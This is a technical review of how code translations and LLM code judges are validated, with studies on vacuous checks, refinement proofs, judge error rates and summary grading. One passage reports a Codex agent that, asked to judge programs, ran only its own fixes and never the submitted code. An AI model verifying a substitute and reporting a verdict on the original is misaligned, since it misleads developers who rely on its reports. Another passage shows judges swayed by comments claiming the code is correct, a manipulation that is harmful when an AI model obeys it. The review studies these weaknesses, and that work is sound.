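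Hassnain re-tested the eleven systems whose C originals and Rust translations were both available in runnable form, and found defective translations from every one. He found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs.

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations. For 81 of the 86, the released check never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. For example, the system AdaTrans counted a short program as correctly translated, but the translation crashes when the input `n` is 1, a value that the system's fuzzer never tried. In another example, a translated library function should have appended the first `n` characters of a text but appended all of it. None of the library's 14 tests called the function.

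In three other cases, the check ran a revealing input but compared only part of the result. One test suite printed a failure message but returned a success exit code, and the check read only the exit code. A translation of the compression program bzip2 began every file with 5,000 zero bytes, and the ordinary program rejects such files. The check missed this because it passed each file through a recovery tool first.

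The checks accepted 86 of the 126 defective translations (68%), but this isn't their false-acceptance rate, because researchers mostly release translations that have passed and some of the other 40 had no recorded verdict. The re-test could also have missed defects. When Hassnain planted bugs in translations that had agreed with their sources, the re-test caught 20% to 91% of them, depending on the system.

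The fault was usually in the choice of inputs and rarely in the comparison. FLOURINE's fuzzer, for example, had correctly rejected all six of its defective files, but FLOURINE's developers had released the first attempt at each translation instead of the one the fuzzer accepted.

### Checks that never reach the comparison

VERT, another of the eleven systems, accounted for 48 of the 86 accepted translations. One of those 48 should have computed hexagonal numbers using the formula `n * (2 * n - 1)`. For `n = 3` the C program returns 15, but the Rust program returns 9 because it computes the square of `n`. According to VERT's records, this translation passed both fuzzing and a bounded model checker.

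A bounded model checker considers every input and every path through a program up to a fixed limit, such as a number of loop repetitions. To compare two programs, a tester adds an assertion that their outputs are equal. The checker reports a failure if some path reaches the assertion and breaks it. If no path reaches the assertion, the check passes regardless of what the programs do, which is called a vacuous pass.

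VERT's checking program ran the Rust function on the fixed value 12 before it chose an input for the copy of the C program, so the checker could not reach the assertion. According to Hassnain, none of VERT's 90 recorded passes from the bounded checker had reached the assertion, and 21 of those passes were for defective translations.

VERT's fuzzing check had a similar fault. The released command only replayed saved inputs, and just 2 of the 506 benchmark programs had any. The records don't show whether the original passes came from that command or from real fuzzing.

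A simple way to find a vacuous check is to replace the assertion with one that is always false. If the check still passes, it never reached the assertion.

### Agents that write tests in both languages

Most of these tools work with only one pair of languages because each pair needs its own converters. MatchFixAgent, built by Ibrahimzada and colleagues, avoids the need for converters by using language models. It uses six prompts to compare separate aspects of the two functions, such as control flow, library calls and error handling. An agent then writes and runs tests in both languages, and another agent gives the verdict.

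With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system judged 99.2% of 2,219 function pairs at an average cost of $1.22. Existing tools judged 71.6%, and their failures were often due to crashes or to project tests that didn't cover the function.

Two of the researchers manually checked 110 pairs on which MatchFixAgent and the existing tool agreed. The shared verdict was right for 106 of them, or 96.4%. In one of the four errors, both systems called a correct translation wrong because of a compilation bug elsewhere in the project.

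Pairs on which two systems agree are likely to be easier. The researchers also examined 145 disagreements, of which MatchFixAgent was right in 88 (60.7%). If both shares held for all 1,571 pairs with two verdicts, MatchFixAgent would be right about 87% of the time and the existing tools about 81%. These estimates are rough because the researchers drew similar numbers of pairs from projects of very different sizes. On one benchmark of human-written translations, MatchFixAgent was right in only 12.5% of the disagreements.

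The two kinds of grader make different mistakes. Of the existing tools' 88 wrong verdicts, 42 came from weak tests and 27 from faulty conversion between languages. One such conversion changed a Go character into a different character in Rust. Hallucination caused 30 of MatchFixAgent's 57 wrong verdicts. In seven others, it found a real difference, but on an input that could never occur when the project was used as intended.

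### Proving that a translation is correct

Translation validation checks each translation individually, so nobody has to prove that the translator is always right. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) presents R2C2, a tool that checks translations using proofs that cover every valid input.

R2C2 proves refinement, which means that the Rust program can do only what the C program could also do. The relation is one-way because C programs can have undefined behaviour. Suppose `i` is a position in a list of length `n`, the C source computes `((i - 1) % n + n) % n`, and the Rust translation returns `n - 1` when `i` is 0 and `i - 1` otherwise. The two agree wherever the C result is defined. For some positions in very long lists the C result is undefined, so any Rust result is allowed there, including the correct one that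 this translation returns. The Rust program therefore refines the C program, but not the other way round.

The method has four steps:

1. Compilers turn both programs into LLVM IR, a lower-level language used by compilers for C and Rust. This is necessary because the existing formal definitions of C and Rust do not describe programs in the same terms.
2. An agent pairs up the two functions' arguments. For example, it may match a pointer and a length in C with a single list in Rust. R2C2 then adds code that gives both functions the same values.
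3. A second agent writes a proof that the two programs start in matching states and end in matching states. For a loop, it usually has to find a statement that is true at the start of every repetition in both programs.
4. Rocq, a program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects the result. An error by the agent in step 3 can make the proof fail but cannot make a false one pass.

If the second agent decides that no proof exists, it proposes an input on which the programs differ, and R2C2 runs both to check.

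Kim and colleagues tried R2C2 on GPT-6 Sol's translations of 519 short C programs averaging 13 lines. R2C2 proved 486 of the translations correct (94%), gave counterexamples for 26 and failed on 7 because of features it doesn't support.

Only 3 of the 26 counterexamples were genuine. In one, the C program stores a text's length in a 32-bit integer. A text of 2^32 + 3 characters overflows it, so the C program processes only the first 3 characters, while the Rust program tries to read them all and stops with an error. A fuzzer is unlikely to try a four-gigabyte text. In the other two, the programs differ only when the computer runs out of memory, and a user might reasonably accept those translations.

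The remaining 23 were false alarms. The C source has undefined behaviour on those inputs, but the compiler had turned it into defined behaviour in the LLVM IR, so the Rust program appeared to break a requirement that isn't in the source.

The proofs assume that R2C2's descriptions of LLVM IR and the library functions are accurate. The compilers must also be correct for the result to apply to the C source and the finished Rust program. The proofs also rely on the researchers' hand-picked definitions of valid inputs, such as positive integers only.

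VERT's checks reported counterexamples for 120 of the translations that R2C2 proved correct, all of them false alarms. In 65 cases, VERT had supplied an invalid input, such as an array of the wrong length. In 32, it had required exact equality where that was too strict, for example when the C result was undefined. In the other 23, its preparation of the programs had changed their behaviour.

Translations took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average, but half cost no more than $1.09. Larger programs take much longer. For a 312-line image-compression library, R2C2 needed 12.6 hours to validate reading a file and 7.0 hours to validate writing one.

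### Asking a model whether two programs are equivalent

A language model can also compare two programs just by reading them. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* with PolyHuman, a dataset of programs that people wrote for programming competitions. For each problem, in each of C++, Java and Python, they took two solutions that passed all the tests and one that failed. They labelled a pair of solutions equivalent if both had passed and non-equivalent if only one had.

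The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the nine models. Each range spans the results across languages or language pairs, with 500 program pairs for each.

| Model | Same language, equivalent | Same language, non-equivalent | Different languages, equivalent | Different languages, non-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.80–0.84 | 0.83–0.93 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.87–0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59–0.66 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.62–0.64 | 0.86–0.92 |
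| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.50–0.60 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.55–0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.02–0.03 | 1.00 | 0.01–0.02 |

The two weakest models in the table almost always answer yes, so they would score about 50% on a test with equal numbers of equivalent and non-equivalent pairs, about the same as random guessing.

OpenAI's o4-mini judged code about as well across languages as within one. Its false-acceptance rate across languages was 7% to 13%, and its false-rejection rate was 15% to 19%. Suppose it judged 1,000 translations, 900 of them correct, with those rates at 10% and 17%. It would accept 747 correct translations and 10 wrong ones, so an acceptance would be fairly reliable. But it would reject 153 correct translations and 90 wrong ones, so most of its rejections would be mistakes.

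Real translations may be harder to judge than these pairs. A faulty translation usually resembles its source closely, while different people wrote the PolyHuman programs independently. Among non-equivalent pairs, o4-mini was more likely to answer yes when the programs had a similar structure. It was also less accurate on harder problems. From the easiest to the hardest, its rate of yes answers fell from 83% to 54% for equivalent same-language pairs and rose from 6% to 33% for non-equivalent ones.

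o4-mini also gave inconsistent answers on 18% of 900 pairs when run three times on each pair with the same settings.

They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash 81 of those pairs, all of which o4-mini had got wrong in at least two of the three runs. Both newer models gave the labelled answer on 19 pairs, only Opus did on 17, and only Gemini did on 12. All three models missed 24. The researchers chose these pairs because o4-mini had got them wrong, so the results don't show how the three models compare overall.

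Some of the labels were also wrong. The researchers found 17 pairs for which o4-mini's answer was defensible or correct. In 13 of these, the problem allowed several valid outputs, so two correct solutions could return different ones. In the other 4, o4-mini was right and the label was wrong, for example because two solutions that had passed all the same tests gave different outputs on another input.

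## Language models as judges of code correctness

The models in the PolyHuman experiment had a second program to compare with the first. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade an output, can also work from just the task description and the program. It needs no tests, sandbox or reference, so a tester can use it on code in any language, even code that won't run.

### What a judge reads and returns

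The judge's prompt contains the task, the program and grading instructions, and a tester can add a reference program or test results. The judge returns a verdict (correct or incorrect), a score, or, if given two programs, a preference for one.

A script then has to turn the judge's text into a grade. Suppose the judge writes "There is no fault in this function. Yes." A script that takes the first "yes" or "no", regardless of case, would record a rejection. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, compared a parser that took the first YES or NO anywhere in the response with one that required the verdict to be on its own line or after an explicit "Answer:". The two parsers gave different results on only 28 of 30,597 answers from recent models. The stricter parser missed some clear rejections because the answer began with "NO." and continued on the same line.

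Verdicts from older models were harder to extract. When Crupi and colleagues tested eight judges, two people checked every extracted verdict. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, a small open model, gave no usable verdict for 22% of the Python functions, while GPT-4-turbo failed on 7 of 1,281. A tester has to decide whether to drop such cases or count them as rejections, and the choice can change a weak judge's error rates.

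Language models often give correct and wrong programs the same score. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,352 pairs of responses to competition problems, each with one correct and one wrong response. When ten open models scored programs separately from 1 to 5, the two programs tied in 37% to 60% of pairs. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs, lower in 7%, and the same in the rest. Asking a model to choose the better program prevents ties, but its choice can't show that both programs are wrong.

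### Asking for more than a verdict

The simplest method is to give the model the task and the code and ask whether the code is correct, yes or no. *CODEJUDGE* (Tong and Zhang, 2024) splits this into two calls to the model. In the first, the judge lists what the task requires, works through the code and reports any unmet requirement. In the second, it sees only this analysis and answers yes or no.

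The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy with each method. HumanEval-X is HumanEval in several programming languages, APPS tasks come from coding competitions, and BigCodeBench tasks need calls to many libraries.

| Method | HumanEval-X | APPS | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 65% | 40% | 42% |
| Analysis, then verdict | 73% | 57% | 55% |
| Direct verdict, with reference program | 76% | 53% | 66% |
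| Analysis, then verdict, with reference program | 81% | 68% | 75% |

Without a reference, the direct verdicts on the two harder benchmarks were less accurate than coin flips. The analysis helped on all three benchmarks, but a reference program helped more on HumanEval-X and BigCodeBench.

The advantage of analysing first was less consistent with a stronger model. Crupi and colleagues tried the CodeJudge prompt with GPT-4-turbo and measured agreement with test results using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.15 for Java and 0.11 for Python with the CodeJudge prompt, compared with 0.16 and 0.05 when the model gave a direct verdict.

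A written analysis can also mislead the judge. When Tong and Zhang added a general instruction to think step by step, GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote a corrected program and then graded that instead of the original. In the 600 wrong CodeJudge verdicts they examined, the judge had misread the code's logic in 53%, misidentified the task's requirements in 26%, and required unnecessary error handling in 21%.

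CodeJudge can also return a score based on a list of faults. The judge assigns each fault to a category with a fixed penalty:

- 0 points for negligible faults, such as a missing import or inefficient code;
- 5 for an unhandled edge case;
- 50 for a logic error;
- 100 for an undefined name or unfinished code.

The score is 100 minus the total, with a minimum of 0, divided by 100. It depends heavily on how the judge classifies a bug. The faulty C version of `prev` scores 0.95 if the judge classifies its bug as an unhandled edge case, but 0.50 if it classifies it as a logic error. Such scores may help rank partly correct programs, but they can't replace a verdict on whether a program works.

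A judge can also compare a description of the code with the task, as CodeSift does. The model writes the description before seeing the task, so the task cannot influence how it reads the code.

### Panels and teams of judges

A tester can also ask several judges and take a majority vote. If three judges each accept 20% of wrong programs and their mistakes are independent, the majority accepts a given wrong program with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. If they all accept the same wrong programs, the rate stays at 20%. Models often share mistakes when they write code, so a tester should measure how often the judges fail together before relying on a vote.

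Dividing the work among several agents can make a judge worse. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (Aly, Assaf and Kobti, 2026) tested MARCH, a multi-agent judge, on pairs of programs from CodeJudgeBench. One agent forms an opinion of a program, a second turns that opinion into separate claims, and a third checks the claims without seeing the first agent's reasoning. MARCH then picks the program with more claims that pass the check.

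MARCH picked the correct program in 20.7% of comparisons, whereas its underlying models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, picked it in 73.4% when asked directly. Most of MARCH's failures were ties. In 76.6% of comparisons, it checked the same claims about both programs, and its checking agent agreed with about 81% of all claims. For two versions of `prev`, a claim such as "the function returns an integer" is true of both, so it can't show which is correct.

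Aly and colleagues then withheld a verdict whenever the claims were identical. Accuracy rose to 36.9% on the remaining half of the comparisons, still far below the direct judge's accuracy on the full set.

### Scoring by log-probability

A model can also score code without writing anything. When it processes a text, it assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Log-probability scoring puts the task before the program and adds the logarithms of the probabilities of the program's tokens:

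```text
score = log P(token 1 | task)
      + log P(token 2 | task, token 1)
      + log P(token 3 | task, tokens 1 and 2) + ...
```

A log-probability score closer to zero means more predictable code. If a small mutation replaces a token of probability 0.1 with one of probability 0.01, the log-probability at that position falls from about -2.3 to -4.6. On HumanEval-X, log-probability consistently separated correct solutions from slightly mutated copies, while explicit judges failed to. The explicit judges, particularly larger ones, were better at grading model-generated programs.

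The failure on mutants may depend on the model and prompt. Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo had both accepted and planted a bug in each. Both models rejected at least 88% of these mutants. But when they rewrote the original functions without changing their behaviour, for example by replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop, GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones. So it probably rejected some of the mutants just because the code was unusual.

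Predictable code can also be wrong. The expression `(i - 1) % n` is a common idiom, so the faulty C version of `prev` could easily score higher than the correct one. The sum also has no natural pass mark, and it falls as a program gets longer. The method therefore works best for comparing versions of a program that differ by a token or two.

### GPT-4-turbo's error rates

Crupi and colleagues compared their eight judges' verdicts with test results on CoderEval, after removing the problems with unreliable tests. GPT-4-turbo was the best judge overall. With a prompt that asked for reasoning first, it had these error rates:

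| | False acceptance | False rejection | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 50% | 28% | 0.21 |
| Python | 35% | 54% | 0.10 |

If half of a set of Java functions were wrong, about 41% of the functions the judge accepted would be wrong. It rejected more than half of the correct Python functions. Removing functions that depended on other code didn't improve the results, so missing context was not the main cause of the judge's errors.

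The researchers also read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections from each of the eight judges. In 37% of the false acceptances, the judge had missed a bug, and in 27%, the task description was ambiguous. The most common cause of false rejections, at 33%, was hallucination, such as criticising a statement that wasn't in the function.

### Comments and names that change the verdict

A judge should give the same verdict if someone renames a variable or adds a comment. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,000 programs that people wrote for beginners' programming contests. Half were correct, and the researchers removed all existing comments before the test. The table shows GPT-4o's error rates on the Python programs, calculated from its accuracy on correct and incorrect programs.

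| Change to the program | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 15% |
| Comment declaring the code correct | 49% | 8% |
| Comment crediting an expert | 39% | 15% |
| Comment crediting a beginner | 29% | 20% |
| Comments describing a different task | 18% | 40% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 45% | 13% |
| Unused function added | 33% | 22% |

Most of these changes made GPT-4o more lenient or more strict without making it much worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones. Its overall accuracy fell only from 74% to about 72% with either the "correct code" comment or the misleading task comments, so a tester who checked accuracy alone would miss most of the effect.

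Other models from 2024 behaved similarly, and some were affected more. The "correct code" comment raised LLaMA-3.1-70B's acceptance of correct Python programs from 49% to 83%, and its acceptance of wrong ones from 17% to 42%. Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across models, but adding eight unused functions raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's false-acceptance rate from 37% to 53%.

Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict roughly halved the average effect on wrong programs, but it also lowered accuracy on the unaltered programs from 72% to 67%. Removing comments before grading is simpler, but it leaves variable names unchanged. The judges in Jiang and colleagues' study were also about one percentage point less accurate on code without comments.

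### The gain from reasoning models

Jiang and colleagues asked 26 judges which of two programs was correct, showing each pair in both orders. The problems came from LiveCodeBench, which collects recent competition tasks. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the incorrect programs, so many of the mistakes were subtle.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct program 82% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 79%. Even Qwen3-8B reached 71%. Among the other models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 58%, and Self-Taught-70B, an open model trained as a judge and much larger than Qwen3-8B, reached 57%. Random guessing would give 50%. The reasoning models were also newer, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

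The order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer whichever program came second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Averaging over both orders makes the comparison between judges fairer, but it doesn't make any single verdict reliable. A tester who needs a reliable verdict on a particular pair can ask in both orders and discard the result if the preference changes.

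In a later version of *CodeJudgeBench*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that renamed variables and misleading comments also changed the verdicts of all the models they tested. So reasoning models still have the weaknesses that Moon and colleagues found.

### Self-preference

A judge might favour its own code. Crupi and colleagues tested for this by subtracting the share of functions that passed the tests from the share a judge called correct. When GPT-4-turbo judged Java functions, the difference was 0.41 for its own and between 0.19 and 0.35 for those of the other seven models. The preference was statistically significant, but the researchers classed its effect as negligible. It may also arise partly because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

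The same measure gave -0.47 for functions written by people, meaning that GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of them although all were correct. The measure could not have been positive, because the study included only human functions that passed their tests. GPT-4-turbo rejected 28% of all correct Java functions, and the researchers interpreted the score for human functions as a bias against human code. Unfamiliar style could explain the higher rejection rate, but so could difficulty, since the correct functions written by models came only from problems those models could solve.

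In one CodeJudgeBench test, a judge had to prefer a correct program to every wrong program for the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 42% of cases when it had written the programs itself and in 82% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written them. Every other judge also did worse on Gemini's programs, so the gap is probably due to Gemini's wrong programs being harder to recognise rather than to self-preference.

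### Six current models on short programs

Jin and Chen reported in *Automated Software Engineering* (2026) that models reject many more correct programs when they also have to explain a rejection and propose a fix. Farrag repeated their experiment in November 2026 with GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash.

The programs were short Python functions from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs (a set of classic algorithms with small bugs), plus Java translations of the HumanEval functions. Farrag ran them on the strongest public tests and kept 1,036 whose labels matched the test results, 424 correct and 612 buggy. Farrag gave each model every program with three different prompts.

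| What the judge had to return | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| Verdict and explanation | not given | 14.0% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 0.8% | 16.0% |

Farrag compared each model's verdicts on the same programs and estimated that the false rejection rate rose by 5.4 percentage points from the first prompt to the last, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 6.7. The models differed much more than the prompts did. With the verdict-only prompt, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of the correct programs and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%.

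Most of these models are small and cheap, and stronger ones made fewer mistakes. With the longest prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the correct programs, compared with 18.6% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Labels that were wrong

The released MBPP tests had a fault that made them useless. Each put its assertions inside a function that nothing ever called. A test for `prev` written this way would look like this:

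```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(3, 5) == 2
    assert candidate(0, 5) == 4
```

This code defines `check` but never calls it, so any function that loads will pass. All 533 supposedly correct MBPP entries passed, and so did 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the assertions, 507 of the 533 passed and none of the buggy ones did. The 533 entries also covered only 91 distinct tasks, so one bad program could count against a judge several times.

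Some programs that passed the stronger tests were still wrong. Of the 424 programs labelled correct, 135 were rejected by at least one model with the longest prompt. Farrag ran counterexamples from the models' explanations and the task descriptions, and checked the results against the written requirements. Farrag found that 77 of the 135 were defective and 29 were ambiguous, and found no defect in 23. The faults in the Java translations included integer overflow and the negative remainders also seen in the C version of `prev`.

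With corrected labels, the false rejection rate fell to 3.7% for a verdict alone and 5.9% for a verdict with an explanation and fix. Counting 29 programs that fail only at numeric limits as correct would raise these rates to 5.0% and 8.7%. The corrected rates may also be slightly too low, because Farrag mostly checked programs that a model had rejected.

The next table compares false rejection in the two studies. The third row also adds the Java programs.

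| Models and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six current models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six current models, labels that match the tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six current models, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

Wrong labels must have inflated the older models' error rates too, but they can't explain the drop from the first row to the second, because both use the same labels. Better models are a likely cause, although the system prompt and sampling settings also changed. For the current models, correcting the labels removed most of the apparent false rejections.

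The 1% false-acceptance rate applies only to bugs that were in the benchmarks by design. The models accepted defective programs much more often among the 79 that Farrag found labelled as correct. Six reviews of each make about 474 reviews. With the longest prompt, the models rejected the program in about 285 of these, so they accepted it roughly 40% of the time. The true rate for such bugs could be higher, since a defect that every model missed was less likely to be found.

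### Explanations and fixes

An explanation lets a developer check the judge's verdict. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a QuixBugs function meant to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It showed that `gcd(35, 21)` calls `gcd(14, 21)`, which calls itself with the same arguments forever. With the model's fix, which swapped the arguments, the function returned 7 and passed the tests.

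When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, judges from other companies found that the explanation identified the planted bug in 99.5% of reviews. The judges also passed checks that used deliberately false explanations, but Farrag did not compare them with human reviewers. The proposed fixes passed the task's tests in 93.1% of these reviews, and in 85.1% of those where the strongest tests were available.

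Fixing correct code is riskier. Of 121 fixes to programs that still counted as correct after the relabelling, 35 (28.9%) failed the tests or did not run, so a developer should check that the reported bug is real before applying the fix.

Jin and Chen's study used the fixes to catch false rejections. Their filter runs the submitted program and the proposed fix on the same generated inputs. It overturns the rejection if all the outputs match, or if the fix fails where the submitted program succeeds. In their study, the filter cut false rejection on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%. With the current models, it cut false rejection on the Python programs from 12.5% to 8.6%, while false acceptance rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The filter worked about as well with only the examples in the task description as with hidden tests.

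The filter had less to correct because many of the rejections were right. In 82 cases, the fix gave a different output from the program labelled correct. The task allowed the input in 64 of these cases, and its requirements supported the fix's output in 57 and the original program's output in 2.

Whether the explanation and fix are worth the extra false rejections depends on who uses them. If 10 of 100 submissions are buggy, either prompt would catch about 9.9 of them. At the corrected rates, the verdict-only prompt would reject 3.3 correct programs and the longest prompt 5.3, but the longest prompt would also give the developer about nine working fixes. An automated pipeline that uses only the verdict gains nothing from the longest prompt.

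### Giving the judge execution results

Farrag also ran the examples in each task description and showed the judges the results. False rejection fell by 1.5 percentage points with the original audited labels, but by only 0.4 points with the corrected labels, where the 95% interval included zero. The examples probably added little because a model can often work out such simple cases by reading a short function.

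Results from stronger tests may help more. Farrag cites a 2026 study by Guo and colleagues in which six models reviewed patches from a coding agent. When given the official test results, five of the six rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. Providing these results is close to giving the judge the answer, since those tests normally decide whether a patch is acceptable.

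A judge that can run code may not run the program it was asked to judge. In a smaller experiment, Farrag gave OpenAI's Codex agent 300 HumanEval programs and permission to use Python. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct (18.2%). In 168 of the 171 reviews where it issued commands, the agent replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix. Such a run can show that the fix works, but it can't show that the original was wrong.

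### Longer files and patches

Error rates on short functions may not hold for larger programs, where a bug can depend on code the judge hasn't seen. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on real GitHub source files averaging about 150 lines. Each file had a correct version and one with an invented method, parameter, variable or import. For example, `df.remove_nulls()` looks like a command in the data library pandas but doesn't exist.

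Claude 4.5 Opus was the best of eight judges. It accepted 6.2% of the faulty versions and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones. It judged both versions correctly in 92.1% of cases, but in 83.4% for invented imports, because the judge has to know which packages exist. The researchers chose examples that had fooled earlier models, so ordinary mistakes of this kind may be easier to catch. Running the files would have exposed every fault, since the benchmark includes only faults that produce an error.

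These files still had to work on their own, which only about 5% of the collected files did. Whether a patch to a large project is correct may depend on code in many other files. The results on single files and short functions don't show how often current judges would accept a patch like the one for Navidrome, which lacked a required database column but passed the official tests.

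## Grading natural-language summaries of code

Unlike a program, a summary has no output to compare with an expected one, but some of its phrases imply a test of the code. For example, "wrapping to the end" implies that `prev(0, 5)` returns 4, and running the C version shows that it doesn't. Most phrases are less precise, and running the code can't show whether the summary leaves out something important or whether a reader will understand it.

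### Four qualities that can come apart

Besides being factually consistent, a good summary is adequate, meaning that it covers what matters, as well as concise and easy to follow. A summary can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

Suppose a developer wrote the comment "Returns the previous index, wrapping to the end" for the Python version of `prev`, and the comment stayed the same when someone translated the function into C. The table compares three new summaries with that reference comment.

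| Summary | True of the Python version | True of the C version | Words shared with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes two integers and returns an integer. | yes | yes | 1 of 7 |
| Returns the previous index, wrapping to the end of the list. | yes | no | 8 of 11 |
| Steps back one place in a circular list. | yes | no | 0 of 8 |

The first summary is true of both versions but contains almost no information. The second is fluent and scores best on word overlap, but it is false of the C version. The third is a good summary of the Python version but would score zero on any metric that counts exact word matches.

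### Human ratings and Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers usually treat human ratings as the standard for summaries. Crupi and colleagues chose long functions from CoderEval, 99 in Java and 99 in Python, and collected summaries of each from its developer and five models. Following written guidelines, three of the nine raters scored each of the 1,163 summaries from 1 to 5 on qualities such as understandability. A summary got 5 for understandability if it needed no specialist knowledge, and 3 if it was easy to understand only for developers who knew that system.

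Krippendorff's alpha measures how well such raters agree:

```text
alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement
```

The observed disagreement is the average gap between two ratings of the same summary. The expected disagreement is the average gap between any two ratings in the set, whichever summaries they belong to. One common version of alpha squares each gap, so a difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one.

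Here are two small sets of ratings, each with three summaries and two raters.

| Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 | Observed | Expected | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 3 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 4.00 | 0.83 |
| 5 and 4 | 5 and 5 | 4 and 5 | 0.67 | 0.53 | -0.25 |

The raters differ by the same amounts in both rows, but in the second row all the summaries are about equally good. The raters' small differences are therefore as large as the differences between summaries, and alpha falls below zero.

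The raters' alpha was lower for conciseness than for adequacy, at 0.58 versus 0.81 for Java and 0.57 versus 0.69 for Python. Conciseness may be more a matter of taste, but its ratings were also bunched together, which probably lowered alpha. The six sources of Java summaries (five models and the developers) had average conciseness scores between 4.45 and 4.92, while their average adequacy scores ranged from 2.88 to 4.68.

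### How closely LLM judges match the raters

Crupi and colleagues then asked five models to rate the same summaries and compared each model's scores with the median of the three human ratings. The table shows alpha for the two best models.

| | Adequacy | Conciseness | Fluency and understandability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java: human raters with each other | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Java: GPT-4-turbo with the median | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
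| Java: GPT-3.5-turbo with the median | 0.18 | -0.23 | 0.41 |
| Python: human raters with each other | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Python: GPT-4-turbo with the median | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Python: GPT-3.5-turbo with the median | 0.17 | -0.37 | 0.25 |

GPT-4-turbo agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other, but only on the adequacy of Python summaries. Even that comparison favors GPT-4-turbo, because it was compared with a median of three ratings, which is steadier than one person's rating and so easier to agree with. The other three judges, all CodeLlama models, showed almost no agreement with people. Two of them gave nearly every Java summary a 4 for adequacy.

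GPT-4-turbo agreed less with the human raters when it was given the guidelines written for them. On conciseness, its alpha with the raters fell from 0.40 to 0.20 for Java and from 0.36 to 0.03 for Python.

As a judge, GPT-4-turbo was better at ranking the sources of summaries than at scoring single summaries. It ranked the six sources of Java summaries by average adequacy in the same order as the human raters, except that it swapped the bottom two, the developers and CodeLlama 7B. Crupi and colleagues found no sign that it favoured its own summaries, which it overrated by only 0.13 points. But the human raters gave those summaries an average of 4.68 out of 5, so it had little room to overrate them.

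Zhou and colleagues found a larger gap between judges and people using Roy and colleagues' ratings. Their judge, SWE-Judge, combines the scores from several prompts to GPT-4o mini. Its average Cohen's kappa with individual raters was 0.05, compared with 0.16 between pairs of raters. The low agreement between raters also suggests that these ratings are a weak standard.

### Checking a summary sentence by sentence

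One overall score doesn't show a developer which part of a summary is wrong. In *ReFEree*, Bae, Na and colleagues (2026) proposed checking each sentence separately. They first had three models summarise 100 functions and asked three people to mark the errors. Of the 384 errors, 35% misdescribed what the code does, 33% were irrelevant or unsupported statements, 15% gave a wrong type and 14% gave a wrong name.

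ReFEree looks for these four kinds of error:

1. **Find the code the function depends on.** A program maps the project's files and collects the definitions of the functions, classes and variables that the function uses directly. For outside libraries, it collects entries from their documentation.
2. **Split the summary into sentences.**
3. **Check each sentence four times.** A language model receives the sentence, the function and the collected definitions. It answers a separate question about each kind of error, returning 1 if it finds no such error and 0 if it does.
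4. **Average the answers.** The score is the number of checks passed divided by four times the number of sentences.

The first step matters because a summary often describes code defined elsewhere. For example, one summary incorrectly described the function `return_package` as returning a package's name as text. The summarised code only called `return_package`, whose definition showed that it returns the package itself.

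Here is how the method should score a three-sentence summary of the C version of `prev`, assuming that the model answers every question correctly.

| Sentence | Error | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| The function takes a position and a list length and returns an integer. | none | 4 of 4 |
| For the first item, it wraps round and returns the last position. | functionality | 3 of 4 |
| Photo galleries and music players often use functions like this. | irrelevant | 3 of 4 |

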